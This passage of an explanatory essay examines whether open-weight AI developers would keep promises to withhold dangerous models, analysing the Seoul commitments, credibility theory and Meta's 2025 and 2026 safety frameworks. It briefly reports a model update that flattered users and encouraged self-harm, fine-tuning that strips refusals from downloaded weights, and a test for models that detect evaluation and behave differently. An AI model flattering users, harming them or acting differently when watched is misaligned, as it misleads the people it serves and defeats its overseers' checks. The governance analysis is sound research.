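# Would open-weight AI developers withhold a model when their own criteria say to?

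## What open-weight developers promise, and when a promise is credible

A trained large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can release a model in two main ways. In a hosted release, such as ChatGPT, the developer keeps the file on its own servers and users send requests over the internet. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can download it, run it, study it and train it further, though the licence may forbid some uses. Many Chinese laboratories at first built on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. By late 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), the open-weight models of Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were widely used around the world.

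*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most open-weight models are not strictly open source, although people often call them that, because their developers keep the training data and training pipeline private. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, wrote the document with the developer Z.ai. Access can also be partial, as when only vetted researchers can download a model. The important threshold for what follows is when the general public can download the model.

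Publishing weights lets outsiders audit the model, organisations run it without sending sensitive data elsewhere, and small teams build on work they could not have paid for. It also makes the model available to people who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some companies that publish weights have promised in writing to hold a model back if it turns out to be too dangerous. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) calls the real-world effectiveness of such promises largely untested and finds it unclear whether they would hold under pressure.

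### Why a release of weights is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI hosts the model, so it was able to go back to the earlier version. A few months later it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which it could not recall. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares the two cases and reports more than three million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month from one site alone.

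A developer that hosts its model can put a filter in front of it, check who its customers are, watch for abuse, close accounts, patch the model and, as a last resort, switch it off. These controls work only because every request passes through the developer's servers. When people run the model on their own machines, they can leave out the filter, and the developer can't see how they use the model. The developer can still take down its download page, which makes the model harder to get, but existing copies keep circulating.

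Refusals trained into a model by its developer do remain in the downloaded file, but users can remove those too by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on their own examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The largest models take a lot of hardware and skill to modify, and Tse and colleagues expect this to concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors. But they also note that one capable team could strip the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else to download.

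Any restraint on an open-weight developer has to work before it publishes a model's weights, because no later fine or apology can retrieve them. If a company only hosts a model that it should have withheld under its own rules, a regulator or a worried employee may still get the decision reversed.

A promise to withhold weights is easier to keep than it looks, because the developer doesn't have to shelve the model. It can offer hosted access first, or give the weights to a few outside testers, and still release them publicly whenever it likes. For Tse and colleagues, the question is often which channel to use rather than whether to release the model at all.

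### Thresholds, ratings and what is left over

Developers set out promises of this kind in a safety framework. METR (2025), a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, looks for components including capability thresholds, security for the weights, measures against misuse of a deployed model, and conditions for halting deployment. By December 2025, twelve companies, including Meta, had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Zhang describes the logic of these frameworks as nested if-then commitments, in which a model's measured capability crossing a threshold triggers a response fixed in advance. The response may range from limiting access to verified users at a low threshold to no public release at a high one. The withholding threshold is the level of assessed risk at which a developer says it will not publish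 a model's weights.

A natural way to draw such a line is by uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone attempting a harmful task, compared with a stated baseline such as a search engine. Suppose testers measure how much a model helps biology students plan the growth of a dangerous virus. With refusals and filters switched off, it helps a great deal, so the developer gives it a pre-mitigation rating of high risk. The developer then adds refusal training, a filter for questions about pathogens and a ban on accounts that keep asking. When it tests again, the model helps the students very little, so the developer rates the remaining risk, called the residual risk, as moderate.

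It matters a great deal which of these two ratings the developer compares with its threshold. Residual risk is a reasonable choice for a hosted model, because the safeguards stay in place. When users download open weights, the filter and the account ban no longer apply. The only safeguards left are those built into the weights, and further training can remove them. A developer that counts safeguards any user can delete will rate the risk too low. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a given threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

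Some assessments instead consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents this as one approach to open-weight models. It makes some sense, because a model that adds nothing to what is freely available can do little new harm. But it also makes one company's threshold depend on what its competitors have published. Each risky release raises the baseline for the next, so small increases can add up to a large one even if each release looked acceptable.

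### What the companies undertook at Seoul

OpenAI and a few others already had frameworks when sixteen companies agreed to a common set of commitments on 21 May 2024, the day the United Kingdom and South Korea opened an AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists among the signatories Meta, the French developer Mistral AI and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), all of which publish weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not sign, according to a table by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

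Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to name thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Companies would go on to develop and deploy a model only if "they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The strictest commitment is at the end of paragraph IV, where the companies promise, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" when no safeguards can hold its risks under those limits.

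This is strong for a voluntary text. It covers development as well as release and has no exception for when a competitor goes ahead. But the surrounding text weakens it. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and does its own assessments. A company may also change its approach later if it announces the change and gives reasons.

The commitments also apply only to frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by six to twelve months, so a company with such a model could argue that the commitments do not apply to it. The text also uses the same word, "deploy", for both hosting a model and publishing its weights.

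In the same announcement that carried Meta's promise to withhold models, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, presented Llama 3 and called wide access to the technology essential. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt models that pose extreme risks but added that regulation would have to accompany it. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries agreed at the close of the summit to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues still find no stated thresholds specific to open-weight models.

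### How a sincere promise comes undone

The promises made at Seoul could fail even if everyone who made them was sincere. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explain why with the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build houses there, so its best policy at first is to announce that it will never pay for dams. People build anyway, because they foresee that once the houses stand, the government's best policy will be to protect them, and that it will then build the dams.

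In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, a planner who decides afresh in the second period doesn't account for how people's expectations of that decision affected what they did in the first. Kydland and Prescott attribute this to the lack of a mechanism that would make the later decision-maker consider that effect, not to short-sightedness.

A promise to withhold a model works in much the same way. When the developer makes it, the dangerous model does not exist, so the promise requires almost no sacrifice and may earn some goodwill from governments and staff. Once the model exists, the developer has already received any goodwill and paid for the training. It then only has to weigh what it would gain by releasing the model against what it would lose by breaking its word.

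The remedy is to change the situation before the choice has to be made. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying that he won't pay more convinces nobody, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would be better off walking away. The seller can see this and accepts $16,000.

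Schelling adds, however, that the seller may pay the third party to release the man from the bet. A commitment holds only as long as the person who can cancel it chooses not to. With a safety framework, that person is normally the developer, who wrote the document and can amend it.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a state's leader can make a commitment believable. Leaders can tie their hands, for example by publicly vowing to defend an ally, so that voters will punish them if they back down. They can also sink costs by paying up front, for example to mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method and do better on average by tying their hands, although he concedes that the logic against bluffing fails in some real cases.

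A promise to withhold a model is more credible when the developer has tied its hands, for example by signing a contract that makes it pay a penalty for releasing a model above the threshold. Sunk costs, such as heavy spending on a testing team, are weaker evidence. They may show that the company cares about the danger, but they don't change its choice on release day because the money is gone whether or not it releases the weights.

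### Four conditions of credibility

A commitment is credible when others have reason to believe that the developer will keep it even though keeping it is costly. For a promise to withhold weights, this comes down to four conditions:

- the trigger is clear;
- keeping the promise is in the developer's interest, or someone can force the developer to keep it;
- outsiders can see a breach;
- a breach has consequences.

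Schelling advises anyone who makes a threat to leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in deciding whether its conditions have been met. If the limits are vague, everyone involved will find reasons to think that nobody has reached them yet. A threshold of severe uplift, with no named test, baseline or score, leaves that judgement to the people who want to release the model.

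The trigger also has to cover inconclusive tests. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If the evidence neither proves nor rules out the danger, a rule to withhold a model unless the danger is ruled out would block its release, while a rule to release it unless the danger is proven would allow it.

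Schelling also warns against relying entirely on "some critical degree or amount that will be deemed intolerable", which is nearly the wording of the Seoul commitments. He prefers a series of small steps, each with a modest response, because modest responses are easier to carry out and the early ones show that the later ones are meant. A developer that has already delayed a release over a minor threshold has given outsiders some evidence that it would act on a major one.

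Let G be a developer's gain from releasing the weights despite its promise, C the cost to the company if others establish a breach, and p the probability that they do. The company profits from breaking the promise whenever G is greater than p × C. If the gain is $100 million, the cost is $300 million and the probability is one in five, the expected cost is $60 million, so the company does better by releasing. If the company earns more from hosting the model, G may be negative. It would then withhold the weights even without a promise, so an observer should trust the business model rather than the promise and ask how long that model will last. Where G is large and positive, something outside the company has to enforce the promise, just as Kydland and Prescott's flood plain stays empty only if a law forbids building on it.

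A commitment is verifiable only if an outsider can establish fulfilment or breach without relying on the developer's word. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Schelling notes that it had never fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had raised or cut a country's aid, and the promise was not believed. Open-weight releases pose a similar problem. Everyone can see that the weights are out, but a release is a breach only if the model's risk rating is above the threshold, and the company keeps that rating in its own files. The Seoul text ends with the line "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not say by whom.

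The size of C depends on the consequences of breaking the promise. A court may impose them, a customer may enforce a contract, or the company may lose a reputation it needs for its next deal. Schelling remarks that the right to be sued gives someone the power to make a promise, since nobody deals with a partner who cannot be held to anything. His extreme case is a kidnapper who would gladly free his prisoner if the prisoner could convincingly promise not to inform on him. Both want the promise to hold, but neither can find a way to bind the prisoner once he is free.

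## Reading the commitment in Meta's 2025 framework and its 2026 revision

On 3 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, Meta published the safety framework it had promised at Seoul. The *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025) sorted models into three levels of risk, with the instruction "Release" for moderate, "Do not release" for high and "Stop development" for critical. Meta has since replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, which keeps the three levels but changes the instructions to "Deploy", "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". Mitigations are safeguards such as refusal training and filters.

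The full wording makes it less certain than it first appears that Meta promised in 2025 to hold back its most dangerous models and then withdrew that promise in 2026. Several of the other changes in the revision made the rules stricter.

Both documents describe roughly the same process for rating a model. Meta starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome, it describes threat scenarios, which are ways someone might use a model to help bring the outcome about. It then lists the abilities a model would need to help, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology. Testers look for those abilities and judge how far the model would advance the scenario, and Meta bases the rating on that judgement.

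### Six questions to ask of the wording

Anyone can test a commitment of this kind by putting six questions to its text:

- What triggers the duty? A named test with a score is better than an adjective.
- Against what baseline does the developer measure the danger? A model can look harmless beside other dangerous models.
- Who decides that the trigger has been met, and does that person answer to anyone outside the company?
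- What must follow? "Will not release" and "will apply safeguards" are different duties.
- How can the developer amend the text, and can it do so while a model is waiting for a decision?
- Which models does the text cover?

One bad answer can make the commitment ineffective even if the other five are good. A strict rule against releasing high-risk models doesn't constrain the company if it may redefine "high" when the rule would block a release, or if the model falls outside the definitions.

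| Question | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the rule on release | The model gives "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario | The model "could substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
| Baseline | Existing tools and resources; uplift studies count existing AI models among them | Tools without general-purpose AI when Meta chooses which outcomes to cover; uplift studies still count existing AI models |
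| Who decides | "A leadership team"; senior staff approve the uplift assessment | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| What must follow | High: no external release, and safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate. Critical: stop development | High or critical: deploy only if validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Critical: develop only if risks are "within acceptable levels" |
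| Amendment | Meta may update at any time; an update can move a critical model to high | Review at least once a year; Meta publishes changes with a justification |
| Models and risks covered | Models that exceed the most advanced ones; cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Models likely to exceed Meta's own or the most advanced, or trained with very large computing power; loss of control added |

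### The trigger

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model was high-risk if it gave "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario but did not make the scenario possible. It received the top rating, critical, if it would "uniquely enable" the scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the setting where it planned to deploy the model.

The word "uniquely" drew criticism within days. The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), asked whether a model would still meet the criterion if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same. Meta had already given an answer in its appendix, where it classed a model as critical if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this test would exclude two equally dangerous models from different companies, because the scenario could occur without either one as long as the other existed.

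The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model had to possess all the abilities a scenario required, so a model that helped with a single important step would not be covered. This is a fair objection to the critical rating but a weaker one to the high rating, which only required a model to significantly improve performance on "key capabilities or tasks". Since the high rating governed release, the objection applies more to Meta's promise to stop development than to its promise about releasing weights.

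The release criterion was hard to apply because it depended on the word "significant". Meta conceded in a footnote that evaluators could not yet produce definitive numbers for uplift, and it left the assessment to expert discussion. This was candid and probably true in early 2025, but it also meant that two people could rate a model differently based on the same test results without either breaking the rule.

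Meta writes in the change log to its 2026 version that "substantially contribute to" has replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both the high and the critical rating. This somewhat overstates the change, because the 2025 table did not require a high-risk model to enable anything uniquely. At the high level, which decides release, the standard went from "significant uplift" to "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being "a material factor in a given outcome". It is hard to tell from the wording alone whether that is a lower threshold.

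The threat scenarios are better evidence that Meta lowered it. More models would meet the 2026 version of the first cyber scenario than the 2025 version. The 2025 version required a fully automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network with state-of-the-art defences. Under the 2026 version, a model qualifies if it substantially helps someone break into a network with ordinary defences, as long as the attack causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

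Meta also added a numerical threshold for cyber risk. It gives models simple hacking exercises in which they must find a hidden piece of text on a vulnerable machine. Meta rates a model's cyber risk as moderate or lower if its chance of succeeding within ten attempts is below 75 per cent in every category. A model that reaches 75 per cent in any category is provisionally high-risk, and Meta will not deploy it before running harder tests. Carrying out a complete attack on a realistic corporate network without setting off any alarms, for example, would confirm the high rating.

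Meta offers some of these figures only as examples, and it gives no comparable score for biological capability. But the provisional rating is an improvement, because it blocks release while the evidence is inconclusive. The 2026 definition of critical risk also covers new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot adequately estimate.

Outsiders still can't apply the trigger themselves, because in both versions Meta withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios and the full list of abilities they require. Meta does this because publishing them might help an attacker. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders have to rely on Meta's account of how close a model came to the trigger.

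### The baseline

The choice of baseline mattered in two parts of Meta's 2025 framework. The framework covered an outcome only if it was "net new", meaning that nobody could yet bring it about at the same scale or cost with existing tools and resources. It also defined an uplift study as one that compares people who have the model with a control group limited to existing resources, "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models".

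The last item in that list can change the result. Suppose that 10 per cent of novices succeed at a dangerous laboratory task with textbooks and the internet. A rival's model, already available, raises the figure to 40 per cent, and Meta's new model would raise it to 45. Meta's model adds 35 percentage points compared with no AI, but only five compared with the rival's model, a difference Meta could plausibly call insignificant. It could then rate the model moderate and publish the weights.

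This amounts to measuring marginal risk, and open weights complicate the comparison further. The rival's model may be hosted and refuse most dangerous questions, while anyone who downloads Meta's model could train the refusals out. A fair study would give the control group the rival's model as the public gets it, with its refusals and filters in place, and the gap might then be much wider than five points. Meta's definition doesn't settle how the control group should use existing models.

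The "net new" test could have had a larger effect. Once any AI model made an outcome achievable, that model would be an existing tool, and the outcome would no longer be net new. Meta had reserved the right to remove outcomes that stopped meeting its criteria, so a competitor's careless release could have let Meta remove a whole category of harm from the framework.

Meta closed this gap in 2026. The baseline for the "net new" test is now what people could do with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", and the cyber scenarios compare an attack's cost and speed with what would be feasible without frontier AI. A category of harm can therefore no longer drop out of the framework because AI has made it common. However, the framework still defines uplift studies as ones where the control group has existing AI models, so an individual model can still score low because others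 are just as dangerous.

How much this remaining clause matters depends on how heavily Meta relies on uplift studies. Meta can also ask specialists to try to extract harmful help from the model, or compare the model's answers with those of human experts, and neither method needs a control group that uses AI. The phrase "a material factor" also doesn't require a model to be more dangerous than its rivals. A cautious assessor at Meta could use the 2026 text to reject the five-point argument, but a less cautious one could accept the argument and cite the definition of an uplift study.

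### Did Meta remove a duty to withhold?

The argument that Meta committed to withholding such a model starts from section 4.2 of the 2025 text. Meta wrote that if evaluations gave a model a high rating because of significant uplift, "we will not release the frontier AI externally". The sentence states no exception. The table also labels the high level "Do not release" and restricts access to a core research team.

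"Externally" also had a fairly definite meaning. In its list of release types, Meta used the word for giving a model to trusted partners and for full release to outside developers, and listed models used internally or in its own products separately. The rule was therefore aimed at giving the model to outsiders, including by publishing its weights.

The 2026 version omits the unqualified sentence. In 2025 Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical level and could not be mitigated, it would "stop development and implement the measures" in its table. The 2026 version keeps this sentence but also removes the words about stopping development.

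The opposing case is that the 2025 text already allowed Meta to release a dangerous model once safeguards had made it less dangerous. In the table, a high-risk model requires mitigations "to reduce risk to moderate levels", and the instruction for a moderate-risk model is "Release". Other passages fit this interpretation. Meta described its thresholds as restricting development or release, in extreme cases, "until risks can be mitigated". It also planned to weigh benefits as well as risks for every model below the critical level, including high-risk ones, which would be odd if no high-risk model could ever be released.

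The sentence in section 4.2 is the strongest evidence for an absolute duty to withhold, but it is compatible with a temporary one. It applies to a model rated high, and a model that safeguards have brought down to moderate arguably no longer has that rating. The table is harder to reconcile with a permanent ban. Meta did plan to test safeguards on models it kept in-house, so the instruction to mitigate may have had some purpose other than release, but the target was exactly the level at which Meta would release a model. On balance, a temporary ban fits the whole 2025 text better, and Meta could have cited that text to defend publishing a model it had first rated high and then made safer.

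The revision did change the conditions for release. The 2025 text didn't make clear whether Meta rated a model's risk before or after applying safeguards. In the 2026 version, the rating describes the model before mitigation, and a separate assessment covers the residual risk. Meta can now release a model that it still rates high-risk if it judges the safeguards sufficient. Under the old wording, it would first have had to declare that the model was no longer high-risk.

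Under the 2025 framework, a high rating and published weights would have been enough to show a breach. Someone would also have to examine the evidence for the safeguards to show one under the 2026 revision. But Meta had not promised in 2025 to publish the rating, so outsiders might never have learned of a breach. In 2026 it promised a preparedness report for each frontier release, with the risk rating, test results, safeguards and reasons for deployment. It may redact trade secrets and anything the law requires it to protect.

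The new text also keeps a conditional duty to withhold. Meta may deploy a high-risk model "only if" it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, and its definition of deployment includes open release. Meta is more explicit about chemical and biological risks, where it says it will not deploy a high-risk model externally without strong additional evidence that the safeguards withstand attack. If no such safeguards exist for a model whose weights anyone can alter, Meta would have to keep the weights private to apply the rule honestly.

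Meta's 2026 framework is harder to satisfy than the 2025 version in one respect. In 2025, Meta planned to test a model with its intended release in mind, along with the tools an attacker might add, but did not mention attackers who retrain the model. It now commits to considering them for every open-weight release. Before such a release, it will also do worst-case fine-tuning, which means training the model further on dangerous subject matter to estimate the most that others could get out of it. The effect of these commitments depends largely on what Meta accepts as proof that a safeguard works, and its example for biology is a set of refusal rates.

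For deployment decisions, a model is critical only if its risk "cannot be mitigated in the proposed deployment context", yet Meta may deploy a critical model only if it has mitigated the risk. No model can meet both conditions in the same context, so the rule makes sense only if Meta changes the context, for example by hosting a model that it had planned to publish.

The 2025 definition contained the same qualification, so Meta could perhaps have avoided "Stop development" indefinitely by proposing narrower forms of release. The old instruction to stop was therefore less likely to take effect than it sounded. For someone worried about weights, this loophole is less serious than it looks, because a promise to withhold should lead a developer to host a dangerous model rather than publish its weights.

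Meta's "only if" condition for deployment comes close to the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards fall short. Its condition for development is looser, since the table requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", although the explanation below the table requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta opened the 2025 framework by citing the Seoul commitments, but the corresponding passage of the 2026 version doesn't mention them.

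Meta reversed its default for high-risk models, though saying it deleted its duty to withhold them goes too far. The 2025 framework kept a high-risk model inside the company until something changed, while the 2026 revision puts the instruction to deploy in the heading and the conditions after it. A company under pressure to release may find the 2026 rule easier to satisfy, even if both rules as written permit the same models.

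### Who decides

The 2025 text left the decision to "a leadership team" that Meta did not identify. The team could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Outside experts might help assess uplift "where appropriate", but senior staff approved the final assessment.

Meta named the responsible posts in 2026. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk rating. One passage lets either of them approve deployment, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Naming the posts makes it possible to hold the people in them to account, which nobody could do with an anonymous team, but it doesn't make them independent. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director and oversees the design and operation of the whole testing process.

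The whistleblower arrangements have the same limitation. Meta is developing a procedure for employees to report violations of its framework, anonymously if they wish, and it promises to protect them from retaliation. The reports go to an internal governance team and to the same two officials, so the Chief AI Officer would be among those receiving a complaint that he had approved a dangerous release. Meta's board of directors oversees compliance in general, but the framework gives it no vote on individual models.

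That may have changed since. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced a new independent board structure for governing model releases in August 2026, alongside a 14-page letter about the company's approach to AI. A board that could veto a release would be a much better answer to who decides than either framework gives, but one that only advised would add little. The board's value also depends on who appoints its members and whether they can see the test results before the weights are released.

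### How Meta can change the text

The 2025 framework contained an unusual procedure for models that reached the critical level. If a model appeared to uniquely enable a threat scenario, Meta would pause development and try to reduce the risk. Its experts would then look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If they found any, Meta would add them to the framework as new threat scenarios and rate the model again. According to Section 4.2, the model could then move from critical to high under the updated framework. If they found none, development would stay on hold until Meta had adequate safeguards.

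Suppose a model enables a small group to do laboratory work it could not otherwise do. The experts point out that the group would still need a restricted material, which the model can't help it get. Meta writes a new scenario about obtaining the material and tests the model on it. The model can't make that step possible, so Meta concludes that the group still could not cause the catastrophe and lowers the model's rating to high.

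A decent argument for this is that Meta's 2025 scenarios each covered only an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, and a person stuck at a later step is less dangerous than one who isn't. The model would also be classed at the high level, where Meta still promised not to release it externally. The procedure therefore loosened the rule on development more than the rule on releasing weights.

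But it let the company rewrite the test after seeing the result, when it had most reason to want a different result. If a high rating was only temporary, an update to the framework could move the model from critical to high, safeguards could then bring it down to moderate, and Meta could publish it. Meta would judge both steps. The barrier might also be temporary, because a restricted material can become easier to get, and by then copies of the weights would be out of Meta's control.

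The 2026 version has no equivalent procedure, and Meta now tries to design scenarios that cover the whole path to an outcome. Meta may still remove outcomes and scenarios, but it commits to reviewing the framework at least every twelve months and to publishing a justification in the change log when it changes the text. The two officials who rate the models also confirm the changes.

The April 2026 revision was the first chance to see how that would work. The change log plainly records that "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations" and that "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", but it includes no reason for either change. It also lists no version between the first and the second, although the policy archive AGORA labels its copy of Meta's 2025 text as version 1.1.

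Meta announced the new version in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on 8 April, the day Muse Spark launched. The announcement calls the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous", describes the added risks and the new reports, and stresses that the same standards apply to open, hosted and closed deployments. It does not mention that Meta had removed the instruction not to release. "More rigorous" is a defensible description of the testing rules, but someone who read only the announcement would not know that Meta had also rewritten the consequences.

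### Which models and risks the text covers

A commitment can fail before anyone tests a model if the model falls outside its scope. Meta's 2025 framework defined its scope in two different ways. In the introduction, it applied to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but in the appendix, a frontier model had to "exceed" them. The second definition exempted a model that only equalled the best in the world, as well as one that trailed by a few months. This was a serious gap because open-weight models usually trail.

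The 2026 definition is much wider. It covers any new or substantially modified general-purpose model that is reasonably likely to be more capable, in one of the dangerous areas, than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models. It also covers any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, whatever its abilities, and any model likely to be at least as advanced as one Meta has already found could, without safeguards, contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

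The last provision is valuable for open weights because a company might keep its best model on its own servers and publish a cheaper one of equal ability a year later, when the frontier has advanced. The 2025 appendix would have exempted the cheaper model, but the new definition covers it, provided that Meta rated the earlier model as dangerous. Meta must also promptly update a model's preparedness report if a move from closed deployment to open release materially changes its earlier risk assessment.

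The 2026 revision also covers more risks. The Center for AI Policy had complained that the first framework dealt only with people misusing a model and ignored what AI agents might do on their own. In 2026 Meta added loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. One test is whether a model can tell that it is being evaluated and behave differently as a result.

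The group's remaining complaint was that nothing in the United States required Meta to follow its own framework. Meta could not have fixed this by revising the framework, but state legislators have since begun to address it.

### The version in force after April 2026

When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, it said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had evaluated the model under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", the framework's third title in twenty months. Meta did not say in the announcement whether the rules had also changed, so anyone judging the release first has to establish which text applied to it.

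Meta added that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Under the April wording, that could mean two things. Meta may have rated the model's risk as moderate before applying any safeguards, in which case it matters little whether users can remove them. Or it may have rated the risk as high and judged that the safeguards reduced it, in which case the decision to publish is only as sound as the evidence that those safeguards survive retraining.

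## Working out whether withholding would be in the developer's interest

Both versions of Meta's framework leave it to Meta to decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish. How a company uses that discretion depends partly on what it would gain or lose. As a simple test, a self-interested developer will withhold a model that its own rules tell it to withhold only if

B < pL + H

This is the earlier comparison of G with p × C, with one new term, H. B replaces G as the gain from releasing the weights, L replaces C as the loss if outsiders detect the breach, and p is still the chance that they do. H is the harm the release causes the developer itself, whether or not anyone shows that it broke a promise. For example, if someone uses the model to break into the developer's network, H includes the cost of repairs.

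Suppose, with invented figures, that B is $500 million, H is $50 million and p, the chance of detection, is 0.3. The developer withholds the model only if $500 million is less than 0.3L + $50 million, so L must exceed $1.5 billion, three times the gain. If p falls to 0.1, L must exceed $4.5 billion, but if p rises to 0.9, L need only exceed $500 million. Making breaches easier to detect can therefore encourage withholding as much as raising the penalty does.

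A loss of $1.5 billion would not ruin the largest developers. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta recorded $2.4 billion in charges for legal proceedings and still made an operating income of $18.8 billion (Meta, 2026). Withholding a model would be in the interest of a company that size only if the expected loss from releasing it exceeded the gain, and even a very large loss may not exceed it.

Anyone estimating B should compare publishing the weights with the developer's next-best option, which is usually to host the model. Using invented figures again, if publishing would bring in $700 million and hosting $200 million, B is $500 million. If hosting would instead bring in $900 million, B is minus $200 million.

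H is usually a small part of the total harm. Suppose a release leads to $10 billion of damage and the developer bears $50 million of it. The other $9.95 billion falls on people who have no say in the decision, and a purely self-interested developer ignores it. A release can therefore be profitable for the developer even if it leaves everyone else much worse off.

### What a company gains by publishing weights

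Outsiders can't calculate B exactly, but executives' statements to investors give a fair idea of what it includes. On a February 2024 call, Zuckerberg explained why Meta gave Llama away (transcript in Meta, 2024). He said that open-source software often becomes an industry standard, and that when other companies build on Meta's tools, Meta can more easily bring their innovations into its products. He said openness also helped Meta recruit, because researchers and engineers like to work on systems that many people will use. VentureBeat's report of the call quotes him as adding that outside work on efficiency lowered Meta's computing costs.

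He also argued that publishing Llama "doesn't reduce our main advantages", because Meta had its own data and its own products to build the models into. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and people who download its model for free still see adverts on Instagram.

This also lets Meta weaken rivals that sell access to models. Those rivals must recover training costs from their customers, and a free model of similar quality limits what they can charge. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2 on tap* says Meta can "box in" these companies because it doesn't depend on selling models. Meta doesn't automatically gain when a rival loses a sale, but it benefits if the rival then has less money to compete with it for users and staff, or if Meta avoids relying on the rival's technology.

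That kind of dependence clearly bothers Zuckerberg. In his open letter of July 2024, quoted by the NZ Herald, he complained about the fees and "arbitrary rules" that Apple imposes on companies whose apps run on iPhones. The newspaper compared Meta's plan to Google's use of Android, which gives Google influence over the mobile industry. It also said that Meta, unlike Microsoft and Google, had no large cloud business for selling AI to other companies.

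B is different for a company that does have a cloud business, because a popular open model gives customers a reason to rent its servers, and the company earns money each time they run the model. Nvidia, which makes the chips, benefits in a similar way. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) reports that developers can get the weights of Muse Spark Open through services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some of the value of Meta's releases therefore goes to other companies, and Meta's B should include only the part that comes back to Meta.

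Developer loyalty is also valuable but easier to lose. A Meta executive told the NZ Herald that people had downloaded Llama models 300 million times by July 2024. Many of them built projects on Llama and wanted to know there would be a next version. When Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026, *Life After Llama* reported concern among these developers and called the change a significant loss for them.

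Political favour may be worth more than all of this, though its value is the hardest to estimate. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Zuckerberg welcomed a new US administration that "prioritizes American technology winning". Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*, suggests that open models help Meta stand out from its rivals and give it a political argument for government support. Meta wants specific things from the government, including looser rules on the data it may use for training. If publishing weights helps Meta get them, the benefit will not appear in any model's sales figures.

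### How Zuckerberg's case for openness changed

Zuckerberg has set out his views on open models in three essays, each about a year apart. In the first, a letter from July 2024, he gave safety as a reason to publish model weights. He argued that researchers and regulators could examine open tools more easily than closed ones, and that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. On this view, publishing weights was good for Meta and for everyone else, so Meta would hardly expect to use a threshold for withholding them.

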